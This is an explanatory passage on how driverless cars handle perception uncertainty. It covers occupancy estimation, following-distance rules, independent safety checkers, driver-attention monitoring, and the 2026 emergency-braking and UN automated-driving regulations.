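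For a driverless car, the case for several kinds of sensor still seems stronger than the case for cameras alone. Tesla's overlapping cameras protect against one dirty lens, but darkness or a dust cloud affects all of them, which makes β large. Better software can settle a disagreement between sensors but cannot recover light that never reached the camera. Nobody has published a trial comparing otherwise identical cars with and without the extra sensors, so the number of crashes they prevent is still unknown.

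### Detecting something solid without naming it

Occupancy estimation divides the space around the car into small blocks and estimates the probability that something fills each one. It needs no class, so a mattress gets the same treatment as a car. In the classic version, the software updates each block's odds with every new sensor reading:

odds after = odds before × P(reading | block filled) / P(reading | block empty).

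Suppose a block starts with a 1% chance of being filled, or odds of 1 to 99, and each lidar sweep gives a reading that is four times as likely if the block is filled as if it is empty. After three sweeps the odds are 64 to 99, a 39% chance. After four they are 256 to 99, or 72%. At ten sweeps a second, four sweeps take 0.4 seconds, half the time available in the city street example. The calculation treats the sweeps as independent, so if a cloud of exhaust hangs in the air for a second, its estimated chance of being solid will keep rising.

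Newer systems, including Tesla's, use a neural network to estimate occupancy from camera images. This network has to infer depth, and it may mark a pale trailer against a pale sky as empty space.

Occupancy takes a lot of computing, because a region 100 metres square and 4 metres high contains 5 million cubes with sides of 20 centimetres. It also does not identify objects. Steam from a manhole and a concrete block both fill space, and a filled cube does not show whether the object is a child, who may run, or a bin, which will not. Engineers can add a score for how harmful each object would be to hit, but the score can be wrong, as it was for Waymo's utility pole. Most designs therefore use occupancy alongside the object list.

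Some blocks are hidden, such as those behind two parked vans, so the car can't tell whether they are filled or empty. A careful planner treats them as places a person could come from. If someone could step out 10 metres ahead, and the car needs half a second before it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop in time only if it is travelling at 32 km/h or less. On a street lined with parked vehicles, the car would have to stay at or below that speed the whole way, which few human drivers do.

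### Passing doubt on to the planner

If the perception system reports a 28% chance of a pedestrian instead of discarding the detection because it falls below a threshold, the planner can slow the car. Decelerating at 2 metres per second squared for one second takes the car from 50 to 43 km/h and shortens its braking distance from 13.8 to 10.1 metres. If nobody is there, the trip takes slightly longer.

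In decision theory, the car should slow down when

p × (cost of a collision) > cost of slowing,

assuming for simplicity that slowing prevents the collision. If engineers rate a collision as 10,000 times worse than an unnecessary slowdown, the car should slow for any chance above 1 in 10,000. The perception stage's probabilities then have to be accurate at very low values, and checking them there takes tens of thousands of examples. Neural networks also tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, which is when the planner most needs to know about the doubt.

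Too much uncertainty causes a different failure, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described in 2010 as the "freezing robot problem". A robot crossing a crowd predicts each person's position with growing uncertainty, until every route looks unsafe and it stops. A car that stops like this in a motorway lane becomes a hazard.

### Emergency braking and safe distances

A checker sits between the planner and the controls and can overrule the plan. The simplest kind, automatic emergency braking, waits until a crash is close, so it often reduces the impact speed without preventing the crash. In an example from the NTSB, a car doing 74 mph begins full braking 146 feet (45 metres) from a stopped vehicle and hits it at 39 mph. The braking lowers the estimated chance of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

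Other checkers act earlier. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) lists formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system obeys a rule, among the ways to stop errors spreading through a modular pipeline. The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye published in 2017. It covers following distance, sideways distance, right of way and blocked views.

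The following-distance rule assumes the worst. The car in front, travelling at v_f, brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The car behind, travelling at v_r, accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ, and only then brakes, at b_min or harder. To avoid a collision, it must start at least this far back:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars are doing 30 metres per second (67 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. Then

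d_min = 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.3 = 39 metres,

a gap of 1.3 seconds. If engineers promise only gentle braking, with b_min at 4, the distance doubles to 79 metres. Other drivers will keep cutting into a gap that long, while the shorter one is safe only if the car really can brake at 6 on that road surface.

The proof that these rules prevent collisions assumes that the car has the correct position and speed of every road user. If the checker uses the same object list as the planner, errors in the list affect both. Suppose the list overstates the front car's speed by 1.4 metres per second, a typical error for the simple velocity estimate that Schreier and colleagues used. The required distance is then 5.4 metres too short. If the front car is missing from the list, there is no distance to check, and the checker approves every plan.

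Suppose a system makes a dangerous plan once every 10,000 hours, half the time because of perception errors and half the time because of planning errors. A checker that shares the system's perception and catches 99% of the planning errors, but none of the perception errors, would still leave one dangerous plan about every 19,800 hours, cutting the risk by only about half.

A checker with its own sensors and software could catch both kinds. Waymo's safety report describes a similar backup system, which runs alongside the main software and can slow or stop the car to avoid a collision. Separate equipment costs more, though, and a simpler perception system usually produces more false alarms. Engineers then let it act only when a hazard is nearly certain, as Ford did, so it misses some hazards.

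### A learned driver with a separate verifier

Several companies now pair a network that proposes a path with other software that accepts or rejects it. In the design Waymo described in December 2025, the model also outputs signals that a separate layer in the car uses to validate the path.

In 2024 Mobileye published a design with three parts, called primary, guardian and fallback. The primary proposes an output, such as a path or a lane. The guardian checks whether it is valid, and if not, the car uses the fallback's output. The design fails only if at least two parts fail together, so if each part fails independently at a rate p, the combined rate is about 3p². If p is 1 in 10,000, the combined rate is about 1 in 33 million. The common-cause problem applies here as well, and a guardian that uses the primary's camera features would remove much of the gain.

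NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a similar pairing in January 2026. An end-to-end model drives when a safety evaluator is confident in it, and a conventional stack with hand-designed limits takes over otherwise. The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car to use this arrangement. None of the three companies appears to have published how often its checker overrules the learned model, or how often it is wrong to do so.

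In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) added a checker to the driving network TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser, in the CARLA simulator. The checker assigns each road user a risk that falls with distance, and raises it for an ambulance or for something directly ahead. It also assigns risk around kerbs, lane lines that the car should not cross, and junctions where the car must give way. If the highest risk along the network's planned path exceeds a threshold, a conventional planner takes over and searches for a lower-risk path.

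They ran 160 scenarios in which a car or an ambulance drove through a red light.

| Crashes in 160 scenarios | TransFuser++ alone | TransFuser++ with checker | Newer TransFuser v6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the other vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| With trees or fences | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The checker prevented most of the original crashes but caused seven new ones, all at one junction where the backup planner planned a sharper turn than the car could make. In total, the older network with the checker crashed 12 times, and the newer network alone crashed 8 times. Janssen and colleagues did not test the checker on the newer network, so it is unclear whether combining the two improvements would reduce crashes further.

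The test conditions also favoured the checker. It used TransFuser++'s own object boxes, but the simulator supplied the true speeds and lane positions and identified the ambulances. The software also ran slower than real time. The network's path extends only 12.5 metres, so at 50 km/h the checker checked only the next 0.9 seconds of driving, a shorter distance than the car needs to brake.

On nuPlan, rule-based refinement also improved the learned Diffusion Planner. Because nuPlan gives planners perfect perception, this result shows that rules can correct a learned planner's decisions, but not whether they help when perception misses an object.

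### Keeping the car where it can see

A company can also reduce the harm from perception errors by not driving where they are likely. Waymo does this when it tightens its weather limits or withdraws from freeways. A car can easily check its position against a map, but it has to detect fog with sensors that the fog has degraded, and by the time it does, it is already in the fog. It then has to slow down, pull over or stop, and the Cruise crash in which a car dragged a pedestrian showed that pulling over can be dangerous.

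Limits on when drivers can use a system lose the carmaker customers, so it has a reason to set them loosely. Ford let drivers use BlueCruise hands-free at up to 80 mph, although emergency braking tests at the time only went up to about 50 mph. According to the NTSB, a lower speed limit in roadworks did not restrict the system unless the driver had switched on a separate speed-limiting feature, and drivers could turn emergency braking off and keep using BlueCruise. The board recommended that Ford require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on. It also wants federal guidelines that set a top speed according to what the whole system can do. A 50 mph limit would make BlueCruise nearly useless on a motorway, which explains why no carmaker volunteers for one.

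### The person as a last resort

If a supervised car's other safeguards fail, the driver has to notice the error. Carmakers check the driver's attention with a camera that tracks the eyes, but the NTSB found two gaps in Ford's version. It counted a driver as distracted only after they had looked away continuously for more than five seconds, and a brief glance at the road reset the clock. At 75 mph, a car travels 168 metres in five seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked away for four and a half seconds and then at the road for half a second could watch the road a tenth of the time without triggering an alert.

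The system also could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and the Philadelphia driver was probably looking at a phone. The NTSB wants Ford's system to add up short distractions over time and to detect phones in the driver's line of sight. Stricter monitoring would help, but it annoys drivers, and a driver can look at the road without paying attention.

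### What the rules require in late 2026

The most concrete protection is the US emergency braking standard, FMVSS 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024. New cars and light trucks will have to avoid hitting a stopped or slower vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and in the dark, and brake for pedestrians at up to about 45 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate, with no minimum reduction in speed, so the standard would not guarantee a different outcome in crashes like the two involving BlueCruise.

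Most cars must still comply with the automatic emergency braking rule by September 2029, but that date may change. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, dated 24 November 2026, proposes moving it to September 2031, with 60 days for public comment. In the agency's early tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The test results suggest that many carmakers are not ready, which supports a delay, but a deadline is one of the few things that would make them hurry.

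International standards cover the engineering process. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design or its performance falls short, as when a detector works as specified but has no class for a mattress. A second edition was still a working draft in July 2026, so the 2022 text remains current. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), adds guidance on AI components, including the quality and completeness of their training data. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must later convert into a full standard or withdraw. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

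The main development for self-driving cars is at the United Nations, where a forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for automated driving on 24 June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, record safety data in the car, and report on performance after launch. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

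The forum passed two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. One text is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each government decides whether to adopt it. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft of the second text, notes that the regulation would not change US law automatically and that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy it into its regulations.

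Both texts rely on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring after launch than on pass-or-fail tests. The draft that Sidley analysed requires the system to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, but sets no numerical limits and doesn't require any particular technology. A camera-only car or a pure end-to-end network could therefore qualify if its maker presented a strong enough safety case.

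The approach avoids a weakness of fixed tests, which Ford's cars passed at speeds well below those of their fatal crashes. But it gives wide discretion to officials who may know less about the system than the company does. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, describes the regulations as the start of an evolving framework, not as proof that the technology works.

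The text for countries that approve vehicles before sale is not yet in force. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, governments have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members do so, the text will become binding at the end of January 2027 on members that have not opted out. UN News expected it to take effect sooner, in about a month.
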